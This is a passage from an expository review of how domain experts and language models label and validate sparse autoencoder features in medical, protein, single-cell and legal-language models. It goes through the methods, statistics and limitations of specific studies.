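The researchers picked the four features that best explain the difference between the two passages. The lower rows of the table show how much each feature adds to the score, calculated by multiplying its activations.

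| | "laboratory" | "retinoids" | "surveillance" | "infant health" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the question | 0.183 | 0.400 | 0.220 | 0.400 |
| Activation on the acne passage | 0.306 | 0.375 | 0.229 | 0 |
| Activation on the newborn passage | 0 | 0.248 | 0 | 0.109 |
| Added to the acne passage's score | 0.056 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Added to the newborn passage's score | 0 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.044 |

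Three features favour the acne passage, and only "infant health" favours the correct passage, which is about newborns. Together the four add 0.26 to the acne passage's score and 0.14 to the newborn passage's score. A clinician can see from this that the system found the right drugs and the right activity but the wrong patients. This is more useful than knowing only that the ranking was wrong, because it suggests a remedy, such as giving more weight to the patient group.

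A clinician might also notice a problem with the "laboratory" feature. Laboratory tests measure blood lipids and liver function, so a feature for laboratory testing should be active on the newborn passage, but its activation is zero. The feature may depend on the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", which the passage doesn't contain. Or other features may have crowded it out, since the passage is mainly about survival and only 64 features can be active at once. If the feature were active when only the sentence about blood tests was entered, crowding would be the more likely explanation.

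The researchers chose this example and interpreted it themselves, so it shows what clinicians could learn from features but not that any clinician did. The four features account for only 53% of the acne passage's score and 35% of the newborn passage's. The remaining features contributed slightly more to the newborn passage's score, but not enough to change which passage ranked higher.

Other examples suggest that some labels are too narrow. The "pandemic impact" feature was active on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life. A feature labelled "venous thromboembolism prevention" (preventing blood clots in veins) was active on a question about preventing aortic aneurysms and on the passage the system ranked second for that question, which was about preventing Alzheimer's disease. The feature probably responds to prevention more generally, and MedGemma may have produced the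 narrow label because the few examples it was given happened to be about clots. A clinician who compared the label with the Alzheimer's passage would see the mistake.

### Physicians and the features of hospital notes

Hospitals assign standard codes to each patient's diagnoses and treatments for billing and record-keeping, and language models can predict these codes from doctors' notes. A common way to explain a prediction is to highlight the words the model weighted most, but these words can be baffling. In one case, the highlighted word for the code "postoperative wound infection" was "and".

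*Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) describes autoencoders with 6,144 features trained on such a model's internal activity. The word "and" activated features related to wounds that fail to heal. This can happen because a model's list of numbers for a word includes information from the surrounding text.

The human raters were a licensed physician and a medical scientist trainee, both collaborators on the project. They took an odd-one-out test like Paulo and Belrose's, but with words from hospital notes instead of passages. Each set contained the four words that activated a feature most strongly and one random word, each shown with some surrounding text. A rater who guessed would again find the odd one 20% of the time. The raters did not name features or judge labels.

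Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of autoencoder with simpler ways of finding directions in the model's activity. They also gave the task to OpenBioLLM, a medical language model.

| Source of the features | Human raters | OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with the usual sparsity loss | 49% | 46% |
| Autoencoder with an alternative sparsity loss (SPINE) | 56% | 44% |
| Independent component analysis | 45% | 37% |
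| Principal component analysis | 41% | 29% |
| Single neurons | 45% | 39% |
| Random directions | 44% | 39% |

With the autoencoders, the human raters found the odd word much more often than the 20% expected from guessing, but they also found it 44% of the time with random directions. A random direction has no particular meaning, but the words furthest along it can still resemble one another, perhaps because hospital notes repeat so many phrases. The autoencoders' scores should therefore be compared with a baseline in the low-to-mid 40s rather than 20%.

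By that standard, the evidence for the autoencoders is weak. Most of the human percentages come from 100 samples, so a gap of five points could easily be due to chance. Even the 12-point gap between SPINE and random directions has a 95% interval from about −2 to 26 points.

The raters' comments help to explain the low scores. One feature was easy because its words all concerned heart conditions and the odd one out was "laparoscopic", which refers to keyhole surgery on the abdomen. For another feature, both raters found the odd word because it was the only one that concerned a specific part of the body, but they saw no clear medical theme in the other four. They saw no theme at all for two more features, and said that choosing an answer in such a case was essentially a guess. A physician can therefore answer correctly on this test without being able to name the feature.

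Some features may be easier to understand from their effect on the model's output. One responded to words about food, fluids, slow emptying of the stomach and collapsed lungs. When Wu and colleagues increased its activation, the model became more likely to predict the code for acidosis, a build-up of acid in the body. They regard acidosis as the theme these words share. A physician might reasonably ask whether it does connect them, or whether almost any group of hospital complications could be linked to acidosis after the fact.

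The strongest result in the study involved no physicians. The researchers took 12,891 common words, such as "and", that the highlighting method had linked to a code. For each word, they listed the ten codes most closely associated with each active feature. These lists included the original code for 91% of the words, compared with 37% when random directions were used instead of features. So the features seem closely connected to the model's predictions, even though physicians often can't see what a feature's strongest words have in common.

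### Training an autoencoder on medical text alone

Wu and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on hospital notes, so training on medical text doesn't guarantee features that physicians can interpret, though it does seem to produce more specific features.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* compares autoencoders trained on medical text with the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which Google trained on general text. The researchers used about 195,000 medical question-answer pairs (roughly 50 million tokens) and took the internal activity from one layer in each of two Gemma 2 models. At similar levels of sparsity, the medical autoencoders accounted for about 15 to 20% more of the variation in that activity.

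This is probably because an autoencoder has a limited number of features. A feature for infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever) reduces the reconstruction loss only where a text concerns that disease. The disease comes up so rarely in general text that training uses the feature for something more common. It comes up often enough in a collection of medical questions to justify its own feature.

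The study lists some of the features from each kind of autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, wrote the labels. The numbers are F1 scores, which combine the share of activating passages that a judge finds using the label with the share of the judge's choices that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Trained on medical text | F1 | Trained on general text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
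| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | The term "often" | 0.98 |
| Femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | Statistical measures (mean, average, age) | 0.97 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | Articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Conjunctions and prepositions for exceptions or inclusions | 0.92 | "Block", "blocking" and "obstruction" | 0.94 |
| Hair cells in the auditory system | 0.91 | Images and imaging in medical contexts | 0.91 |

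A clinician could usefully check the medical features on the left, while checking "often" and "a" takes no medical knowledge. But the scores in the two columns are about equally high, because they measure whether a label predicts a feature, not whether the feature matters in medicine. A researcher who selected features by score alone could therefore give clinicians many features for articles and adverbs.

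The contrast may also be smaller than it looks, because the study lists only ten features of one kind and nine of the other, and doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. The abstract mentions human evaluations, but the paper doesn't describe any raters.

About 183,000 of the 195,000 questions in the medical text came from medical entrance exams, where questions often name a disease together with its classic test result. Both example passages for the mononucleosis feature mention the antibody test. A clinician could enter "a student with a sore throat, fever and swollen glands" to check whether the feature responds to the illness as it appears in a clinic, or only to the name and the test.

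The researchers also used a linear formula to predict the reconstruction error, the part of the model's activity that an autoencoder leaves out, from the original activity. A more accurate prediction suggests that the autoencoder missed more features it could have learned. The predictions were more accurate for the general autoencoders than for the medical ones, so a general autoencoder probably misses more of the model's medical features.

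### Experts who check images

In one study of medical images, haematologists assessed the features directly, while in another, a radiologist assessed only the reports that a system produced from the features.

In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 41,906 images of single blood cells. A specialist in cell appearance with about 15 years of experience reviewed 50 features and noted whether each represented something meaningful. *CytoSAE* reports that the review confirmed a variety of meaningful features but doesn't say how many.

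In a second review, the researchers compared two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia and selected, for each one, the 50 features that were more active in that subtype than in the other. Experts then judged whether each feature showed something a specialist would recognise as specific to the subtype. They accepted 32 of the 50 features for CBFB::MYH11, but only 10 of the 50 for PML::RARA.

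The other 40 PML::RARA features were more active in that subtype, but the experts saw no recognisable sign of it in them. These features may reflect something incidental, such as how a laboratory prepared the slides, or a real difference that specialists don't yet look for. The review can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a statistical link between a feature and a disease isn't enough to name the feature after the disease. In the Gleason study, by contrast, the researchers had trained the features to match structures that pathologists already recognised.

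In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) used features to write reports on chest X-rays. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled each feature from the radiologists' reports for the ten X-rays that activated it most strongly, without seeing the images. For a new X-ray, the system collected the labels of the active features and Claude combined them into a report.

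A specialist radiologist reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports written by this system and two others. The feature-based reports needed 7% fewer edits and had almost half the rate of errors with significant clinical impact. These results are encouraging, but the radiologist never assessed a feature or its label. A report can be accurate even if a label is wrong, because Claude was told that some descriptions might be wrong and that it should resolve conflicts by importance or majority.

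In one published example, a radiologist might have caught a possible error at the labelling stage. Most of the ten reports for a feature mentioned an enlarged heart, but only five mentioned an abnormal aorta. Claude still labelled the feature as an enlarged heart "in conjunction with" abnormalities of the aorta. Claude had instructions to join several elements with "and" and to avoid "or", so the label may reflect the instructions more than the feature. A radiologist could test the label on X-rays that show an enlarged heart and a normal aorta.

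### Medical language models in place of clinicians

Clinicians' time is expensive, so some researchers use medical language models both to name features and to test the names. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) had MedGemma name features of a chest X-ray model from the images that activated them. MedGemma then took a detection test on each name, with images instead of passages. Its accuracy was about 70% or more for 21 features with distinct names, compared with two for the original model's neurons. Scores fell when the researchers shuffled the names among the features, so the names contain some information about the features.

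But MedGemma both wrote the names and checked them. If it wrongly treats some shadow on an X-ray as a sign of infection, it may make that mistake when naming a feature and again when confirming the name. The list also contains near-duplicates. Four of the 21 names describe fluid around the right lung, including one "with loculations" (separate pockets) and another "with possible loculations". A radiologist could say whether these are different findings or the same finding worded slightly differently. Renzulli and colleagues conclude that medical experts are still needed to judge clinical relevance and safety.

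The Doctolib researchers checked for this problem by repeating their automated test with two general-purpose models. Gemma 3, at the same size as their MedGemma, predicted activations from the written labels slightly better than MedGemma did on five of the six collections. On CURE, the correlations were 0.48 for Gemma 3 and 0.44 for MedGemma. Medical training doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge of medical labels.

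The hospital-notes study is a rare case in which clinicians and a medical language model, OpenBioLLM, did the same task. Their scores for the standard autoencoder were close, at 49% for the clinicians and 46% for the model. But the model did much worse than the clinicians on the simpler methods. In its results, the standard autoencoder scored seven points higher than random directions and 17 higher than principal component analysis, compared with five and eight points in the clinicians' results. Relying on the model alone would have given Wu and colleagues a stronger case for autoencoders than their physician's answers support.

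## Biologists and the features of protein and cell models

A biologist can't read a protein the way a physician labeling a feature can read hospital notes. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, which databases store as a string of letters, one per residue. The string for insulin begins MALWMRLLPLLA. Protein language models learn from millions of these strings, often by predicting hidden residues. A feature's top-activating examples are strings with some letters marked, and even an expert can't see at a glance what 40 of them have in common.

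Folding adds to the difficulty. Two residues a hundred positions apart in the sequence may sit side by side in the folded protein and hold the same metal atom. A biologist needs to know the protein's three-dimensional structure, its family and the results of earlier experiments to recognise this. Cell models are just as hard to read. Their input lists how active each gene is in a single cell, as hundreds or thousands of numbers in no meaningful order.

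Biologists have spent decades recording what particular stretches of proteins do. Researchers can compare a model's features with these annotations before anyone tries to interpret a sequence.

### Matching features to a database

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. This version has six layers and represents each residue with 320 numbers. Each layer's autoencoder has about 10,000 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that curators annotate by hand. The concepts include binding sites, zinc fingers and signals that direct a protein to a particular part of the cell. The experts in this study are the curators, who supplied the concepts but did not see the features.

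In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. The features covered up to 143 different concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons. In a version of the model with randomised weights, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid. Even an untrained network receives a different input for each amino acid, so a feature for one amino acid, such as cysteine, is not evidence that the model has learned any biology.

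These counts come from the 2024 preprint of *InterPLM*, which later appeared in *Nature Methods*. The revised abstract gives only "thousands" per layer and adds results for a larger ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. A review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features for ESM-2, perhaps from the later version.

A feature counted as a match if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. F1 combines precision, the share of activating residues that belong to the concept, with recall, the share of the concept's residues that activate the feature:

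$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This formula can give a very low score to a feature that a biologist would find easy to name. One feature in the study activates on two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain. (In biology, a domain is a section of a protein that folds or works as a unit.) The test set had 45 proteins with this domain, and every residue that activated the feature was inside it, so precision is 1. But the domain is so long that two residues are only about 1% of it, and recall is 0.011:

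$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.011}{1 + 0.011} \approx 0.02$$

Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain instead of by residue. The feature marks two residues in each of the 45 domains, so its recall and F1 score are both 1.

The change is reasonable and benefits the neurons too, but it means a feature can score perfectly with a label much broader than the feature itself. The label "tyrosine recombinase domain" leaves out which two residues the feature marks and what they do, which is probably what a biochemist would most want to know. Simon and Zou also describe three features for the binding site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. One activates just before the loop where the reaction happens and the others at different places near it, so a label for the whole binding site would not distinguish them.

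A database match can also be too narrow. Three other features matched the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, a group of bacterial membrane proteins. One had an F1 score of 0.998, but the other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 because they respond to barrel-shaped proteins in general. A biologist who looked at the structures would probably label these two "beta barrels".

Across all layers, Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features. The others need a different source of labels, such as an expert, a language model or measurements of the protein's shape.

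### One immunologist, 40 features and 40 neurons

In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025), Claye, Marschall and colleagues had an immunologist interpret features directly. They studied two models of gene activity, scGPT and scVI, using data from 592,317 immune cells. The autoencoders had 5,000 features for scGPT and 500 for scVI.

The immunologist needed a short list of genes for each feature. The obvious method is to pick genes that are more active in cells that activate the feature than in other cells, but this can include genes that have no effect on the feature. If most of the activating cells happen to come from women, for example, the list will include genes that are active only in women.

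Claye and colleagues instead used what they call counterfactual cells. They took a cell that strongly activated the feature and found the most similar cell, as the model represents it, in which the feature was off. Then they copied one gene's value from the second cell into the first and measured how far the feature's activation fell. They put the original value back and repeated this for every gene. With *a*(*x*) for the feature's activation in the first cell and *x̃* for the same cell with one gene's value replaced, that gene's score is:

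$$\text{score} = a(x) - a(\tilde{x})$$

Here is an invented example for a feature with an activation of 2.0 in a T cell that kills infected cells.

| Gene | Activity in this cell | Activity in the similar cell | Feature's activation after copying | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GZMB | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| XIST | 6 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| ACTB | 9 | 9 | 2.0 | 0 |

GZMB codes for an enzyme that killer cells use to destroy their targets. Copying its value removes most of the activation, so the immunologist would see it at the top of the list. XIST is active in women's cells, and it differs here only because the two cells come from different donors. A simple comparison of the two cells might list it, but copying its value doesn't change the activation. ACTB is highly active in both cells and also scores zero.

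The researchers averaged the scores over the ten cells that activated the feature most strongly, each paired with three similar cells. Because the method changes one gene at a time, it could miss genes that carry the same signal. If any one of four genes is enough to keep the feature on, copying each one separately will have little effect, and the list may omit all four.

The immunologist saw each list of genes on a web page, with descriptions of the genes from a public database, and didn't know whether the list came from a feature or a neuron. The lists covered 20 randomly chosen features and 20 neurons from each model. In both models, the features were easier to interpret than the neurons. The interpretations included "cytotoxic lymphocyte", "chemotaxis" (the movement of cells towards a chemical signal) and "myocytes". The last is surprising because myocytes are muscle cells and the data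 should contain only immune cells. RNA from muscle tissue may have contaminated some samples, in which case the label would describe the genes correctly but the cells wrongly.

Claye and colleagues also tried pathway analysis, a standard automated method that checks whether genes known to take part in the same biological process are concentrated near the top of a list. Nearly half of the features remained uninterpreted after both the immunologist's review and pathway analysis. Claye and colleagues suggest that current biological knowledge may be too limited to explain some of these features. They add that the immunologist had to consult resources that the web page did not include.

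Pathway analysis was also limited because, on average, only 3.6 of the 1,200 genes that scGPT takes as input belong to any one process. Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, introduced software that similarly links features to known sets of genes. Claye and colleagues object that such methods can find only what the databases already contain.

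A single expert is enough to support the comparison with neurons, because the immunologist judged both kinds of list by the same standard without knowing which was which. A preference for autoencoders therefore can't explain the result. The researchers' method of choosing genes may have favored the features somewhat, since it relies on finding cells in which the component is off, and features are off in most cells while neurons are seldom at exactly zero.

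But because only one expert named the features, we don't know whether another immunologist would choose the same names. The expert never used them to predict what new cells would do, so the names may be wrong. A feature that an immunologist can't interpret might be obvious to a specialist in metabolism. The sample is also small. If the expert had named 10 of 20 features, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all the autoencoder's features that the expert could name would run from about 30% to 70%.

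### Ratings of protein features

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained autoencoders on the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. They also built a public website, InterProt, which lines up the sequences that activate a feature most strongly and colours the protein's structure by activation. The coloured structure lets a biologist see that a feature responds only to the beginning of a helix, or only to helices buried inside the protein. In the February 2025 preprint, they thank three named people and "many others on Twitter/X" for helping to interpret features, so some of this work took place in public.

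The preprint includes no formal ratings. According to Deep Paper, a website that summarises research, the later conference version reports a blinded study in which human experts rated about 80% of the autoencoder features, but very few of the neurons, as interpretable. The summary omits the number of experts, their training and how far they agreed. Judging that a feature looks interpretable is also easier than naming it correctly, so the 80% can't be compared with the roughly half of cell features that received an interpretation.

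Adams and colleagues' work with probes gives better evidence of what a biologist can contribute. They trained probes to predict properties of proteins from the features, then examined the features that influenced each prediction most. For proteins found in the cell nucleus, these features marked the short sequences known to direct proteins there. For heat resistance, they mostly reflected how common certain amino acids were.

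In an early layer, the probe for disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, relied on a feature for the beginning of the protein chain. Many proteins have a disordered region there, so the feature helps predict disorder. Someone who knew only this might label it "disordered region". A biologist could check that label against a protein whose chain begins with a well-ordered section, where the feature should still be active.

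### Sixteen thousand labels from GPT-5

In 2026, the non-profit research organisation Biohub released new protein models, including ESMC (Rosetta Commons, *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*, 2026). The largest version of ESMC has 6 billion parameters, and its autoencoder has 16,384 features. A group of GPT-5 agents wrote a description of each feature.

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, sort the feature descriptions into eleven groups, including structural motifs (3,096), binding sites for other molecules (2,984), domains (2,254) and catalytic functions (1,189). Only 271 features fall outside these groups. In *InterPLM*, by contrast, more than 80% of the features matched no Swiss-Prot concept. ESMC is a much larger model and may well have clearer features, but the labeling methods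 also differ. A language model will describe a feature even when its examples have nothing in common, whereas a database match has to pass a threshold.

It is not clear whether biologists checked the descriptions. Biohub's model card, *ESMC 6B*, calls them "agent-generated", and a limited search found no account of expert review.

Hu and colleagues used the features to predict which of 161 classes an enzyme belongs to. With only the 64 strongest features of each protein, the predictions were right for 79% of 974 test proteins. Adding the features' strengths raised this to 86%, compared with 80% for BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences. This is good evidence that the features contain information about what enzymes do, but it is little help in judging the labels, because the predictor uses only index numbers and activations. Shuffling all 16,384 descriptions would not change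 its accuracy.

The labels of the most useful features are better evidence. For hydrolases, which use water to split molecules, the most informative feature has a label about the "catalytic triad", the three residues that carry out the reaction in many of these enzymes. For oxidoreductases, the label is about a fold that binds a molecule these enzymes often need. The researchers selected the features without using the labels, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. But they present only six features for each of the seven main classes, or at most 42 of the 16,384 features.

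Some biologists doubt the whole approach. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues used the language model Claude to annotate protein features (*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, 2025). James Fraser, a biophysicist who was not involved, told Lius, "We've got AI interpreting AI", and expected that researchers would then need more AI to interpret the result (*Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*).

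Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested what an AI judge notices about features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. For each of 141 features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to pick which of five short stretches of protein did not activate the feature. It was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule that considered only which amino acids were marked did slightly better, at 36%. Claude therefore seems to have noticed mainly that the marked residues were the same amino acid, which takes no knowledge of biology.

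Claude reached at least 50% accuracy on 17 of the features. It had separately written a description of each, which Jedryszek and Crook checked against database annotations. They split each description into a claim about the amino acid, such as histidine, and a claim about its context, such as zinc binding.

Checking the context takes some care, because most residues that bind zinc are histidines or cysteines. Suppose that 0.1% of all residues bind zinc, but 2% of histidines do. A feature that activates on histidines whether or not they bind zinc will activate on zinc-binding residues 20 times as often as expected by chance, so it could be mistaken for a zinc-binding feature. Jedryszek and Crook avoided this error by comparing the histidines that activated a feature with other histidines. In the example, that comparison gives a ratio of 1 instead of 20.

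The tests supported all 17 claims about amino acids and 11 of the 16 testable claims about context. The other five lacked support even though the features had already passed a screening test. Some of those five may still be right, since some tests had too little data to detect a real link. The study covered one layer of one model and used no human judges. GPT-5's descriptions of ESMC may be better or worse, and biologists could find out by testing a random sample in the same way.

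### Labels based on a protein's shape

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) describe features by the shape of the protein where they activate. For each residue, they take the ten residues on either side and calculate 44 numbers from the predicted structure. These include how sharply the chain bends and twists, how flat it is, how many other residues it touches, and a rough measure of its amino acids.

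For each feature in the smallest ESM-2, they then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers which residues activate it. To see how well the classifier would do by chance, they shuffled the activating positions within each protein 100 times. They ran similar tests with recurring sequence patterns and with labels from InterPro, which combines several protein databases. The table shows the share of features with a statistically significant link to each.

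| Layer | Shape | Sequence pattern | InterPro label for the residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 69% | 42% |
| 4 | 93% | 78% | 61% |
| 6 | 94% | 77% | 68% |

Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that a statistically significant link can still be weak. A typical feature activates on about 1% of the residues in a protein, so random predictions score about 0.01 on their scale, where a perfect score is 1. A classifier that scored 0.03 might be significantly better than chance and still be wrong about most of the residues it picked. The comparison also favours shape, because the researchers fitted a new classifier with 44 inputs to each feature but used only existing labels from InterPro.

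The method's main benefit is detail fine enough to separate features that share a database label, much as Simon and Zou did by hand for the kinase features. It also works for some proteins that come from environmental samples and have no database labels.

Setlur and colleagues also tested some features by removing them from the model (ablation). The model's predictions of which residues touch then changed in the direction that the shape description suggested. This goes further than a database match. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, point out that no reference data exist for how a protein model reaches a decision, so a feature that matches known biology may still play no part in the model's prediction.

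A structural biologist would still have to identify the structure from a description of its shape, for example by saying whether a sharp bend with few contacts is a familiar kind of turn, part of a binding site or something new. Setlur and colleagues built a public website, Geopedia, partly so that biologists could examine the features and make these judgements.

### When an unnamed feature is a discovery

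Adams and colleagues found a feature that helped to predict whether a protein sits in a cell membrane. It responds mainly to long runs of the amino acid alanine, and they could not explain why. They suggest that it may come from a bias in the training data, a limitation of the autoencoder or of ESM-2, or an undiscovered biological mechanism. A biologist might add that alanine is known to be common in the helices that cross membranes, so the feature could be a rough detector of those helices.

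A reader commenting on Sciety, a website that collects reviews of preprints, asked the same question about InterProt as a whole. Only a small fraction of its features looked interesting, and the reader wondered whether gaps in our knowledge of proteins were the reason.

A feature's lack of a database label is weak evidence of a discovery because the databases are so incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 the main database of short motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries. Identifying a motif takes a lot of laboratory work because researchers have to find several protein regions with the same function and then align them. A feature can therefore correspond to something biologists know well but have not entered in the database.

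In *InterPLM*, every protein that strongly activated feature 939 had the same Swiss-Prot annotation, except one. Simon and Zou took this as a sign that the annotation was missing. Reviewers at PREreview, where scientists post open reviews of preprints, asked whether a BLAST search would have suggested the same annotation, and whether it was already in TrEMBL, a companion database with automatic annotations. If so, a biologist could have filled the gap in Swiss-Prot with ordinary tools, without the feature. The reviewers raised a similar doubt about another feature, which Claude had described as identifying a family of sugar-transferring enzymes. Most of the proteins that activated it had only text evidence for that description and no annotated binding site.

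Noise is hard to rule out. Jedryszek and Crook found that keeping only the features that reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a different random seed can discard features that reflect real biology. Four features for zinc binding fell below their stability threshold, as did one for a histidine in a motif found in kinases, although the database supported the labels of all five. The histidine feature activated on 9 of the 23 copies of the motif in the data and on no other histidine in the proteins that contained the motif.

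A feature may also be unnamed because it combines several biological concepts, in which case no single name would fit it, however much biologists knew. Liu, Lei and colleagues, who developed an alternative autoencoder called ProtSAE, argue that features of protein models often combine concepts in this way.

Testing features on new data can distinguish some of these possibilities. Evo 2, a language model for DNA, has a feature that its developers linked to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. In some, it activated cleanly on the viral DNA, but in others it was noisy or activated in the wrong places. Overall, it scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2 for the task. The label seems broadly right, but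 a biologist couldn't rely on it for any particular genome.

An unnamed feature needs to pass the same kind of test. A biologist could first check whether it marks the same pattern in unrelated proteins that weren't used in the labelling, then search other databases and run BLAST. If the pattern holds and these searches don't explain it, the feature is worth testing in the laboratory. For the alanine feature, a biologist could replace the run of alanines in a membrane protein and check whether the protein still reaches the membrane. If it does, the alanines are probably just a clue that the model uses. Otherwise, the experiment would need a control with other amino acids that also form membrane-crossing helices, because replacing the alanines might have broken a helix.

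A limited search found no case in which a laboratory experiment confirmed the label of a previously unexplained feature, though several studies have produced candidates. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes features that predict how well nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Experts interpreted these features by hand. Some marked known sources of stability, such as bonds between cysteines, while others marked residues that nobody had linked to stability. An experimenter could test one of these new links by changing the residue and measuring whether the nanobody's melting temperature falls.

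Drug makers often produce human proteins in hamster cells. Adams and colleagues found that the feature that best predicted when the cells would fail to produce a protein marked a site that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They suggest that these proteins may disrupt the hamster cells' metabolism. An experimenter could test this by altering the site so that it no longer binds ATP and checking whether the cells then produce the protein.

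Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes and still need laboratory work. They chose these groups by searching existing domain annotations for words related to enzymes, not by looking at the features, so experiments showing that many are enzymes would not confirm GPT-5's labels.

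## Lawyers and linguists, who start from concepts already defined

Law and linguistics, like biology, have ready-made lists of concepts. Legal scholars have catalogued the facts that matter in certain kinds of dispute, and linguistics textbooks define constructions such as the passive voice. Researchers can take a concept from these lists and search for a matching feature.

### From a concept to a feature

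To find a feature for the passive voice, researchers collect sentences that contain a passive and similar sentences that don't. They run the model on all of them and record every feature's activation. Then they rank the features by how well their activations separate the two groups, and test the top-ranked ones on new sentences. The linguist defines the concept and writes or checks the sentences.

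Starting from a defined concept can reveal patterns that a labeller who starts from the feature would miss. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* searched for features that are active mainly in one language. One of the English features has an automated label about conversational and narrative fragments, and another has one about numbers, dates and conjunctions in formal writing. Neither label mentions English, probably because the labelling model saw only English passages and had nothing to compare them with.

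But, as with protein databases, the search can find only what is already on the list. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks that start from a known concept, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks that look for one, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. The answer to the headline question might be "surprise", a concept the researcher knew well but had not connected with clicks. They argue that autoencoders are most useful for the second kind of task.

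Simpler methods often work better for known concepts. Peng and colleagues cite an evaluation with 113 classification tasks in which features did no better than a probe trained on the model's full internal activity. That makes sense, because an autoencoder's copy of the activity can't contain more information than the original. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also found features uncompetitive at detecting known concepts, even though the concepts came from the features' own automated labels. A law firm that only wanted to detect a legal concept should therefore use a probe, although a single feature has the advantage that a lawyer can inspect it.

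### Twenty-six factors in trade-secret law

In a trade-secret dispute, one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of taking its confidential information. CATO, a 1990s system for teaching legal argument, lists 26 factors in such disputes, which are typical fact patterns that legal experts drew from decided cases. Half favour the plaintiff, such as "the defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to defect with its information", and half favour the defendant, such as "the plaintiff adopted no security measures".

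Zhang and Ashley (*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, 2026) searched three open models for features that match legal factors. Real judgments usually involve several factors, so Zhang and Ashley had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each about one factor. A second model checked every passage against all 26 factor definitions, and a third settled disagreements. This left 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any. Zhang and Ashley used about half of the passages to choose features and the rest to test those features.

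People then checked a random sample of 220 passages, eight for each factor and 12 without a factor, without seeing the models' labels. They agreed with the labels for 217, or 98.6%. Zhang and Ashley don't say how many people did the checking or whether any of them were lawyers. This is good evidence that the labels are mostly right, though eight passages are too few to rule out problems with a particular factor. The check covered only the passages, and Zhang and Ashley don't report that anyone examined what else activates the chosen features.

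They measured how well a feature matches a factor by its AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that a random passage with the factor has a higher score than a random passage without it, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{with}} > s_{\text{without}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{with}} = s_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose a feature's activations are 5, 3 and 1 on three passages with a factor, and 2, 0, 0 and 0 on four passages without it. There are 12 ways to pair a passage from the first group with one from the second. The passage with the factor has the higher activation in 11 of these pairs, and the exception is the pair with activations 1 and 2. The AUC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

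The table shows the average AUC over the 26 factors at the middle of the three layers tested in each model.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Every factor had a single feature with an AUC of at least 0.86 at that factor's best layer. The weakest match was for "the defendant used materials under confidentiality restrictions", and the strongest was for deception, at 0.999 or above in all three models. Probes trained on the full activity reached at least 0.998 for every factor.

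Despite these figures, a lawyer who used the feature to search for the factor would have to read a lot of irrelevant text. A typical factor was present in about 135 test passages and absent from about 3,800. With an AUC of 0.95, a passage with the factor ranks, on average, below 5% of the passages without it, or about 190.

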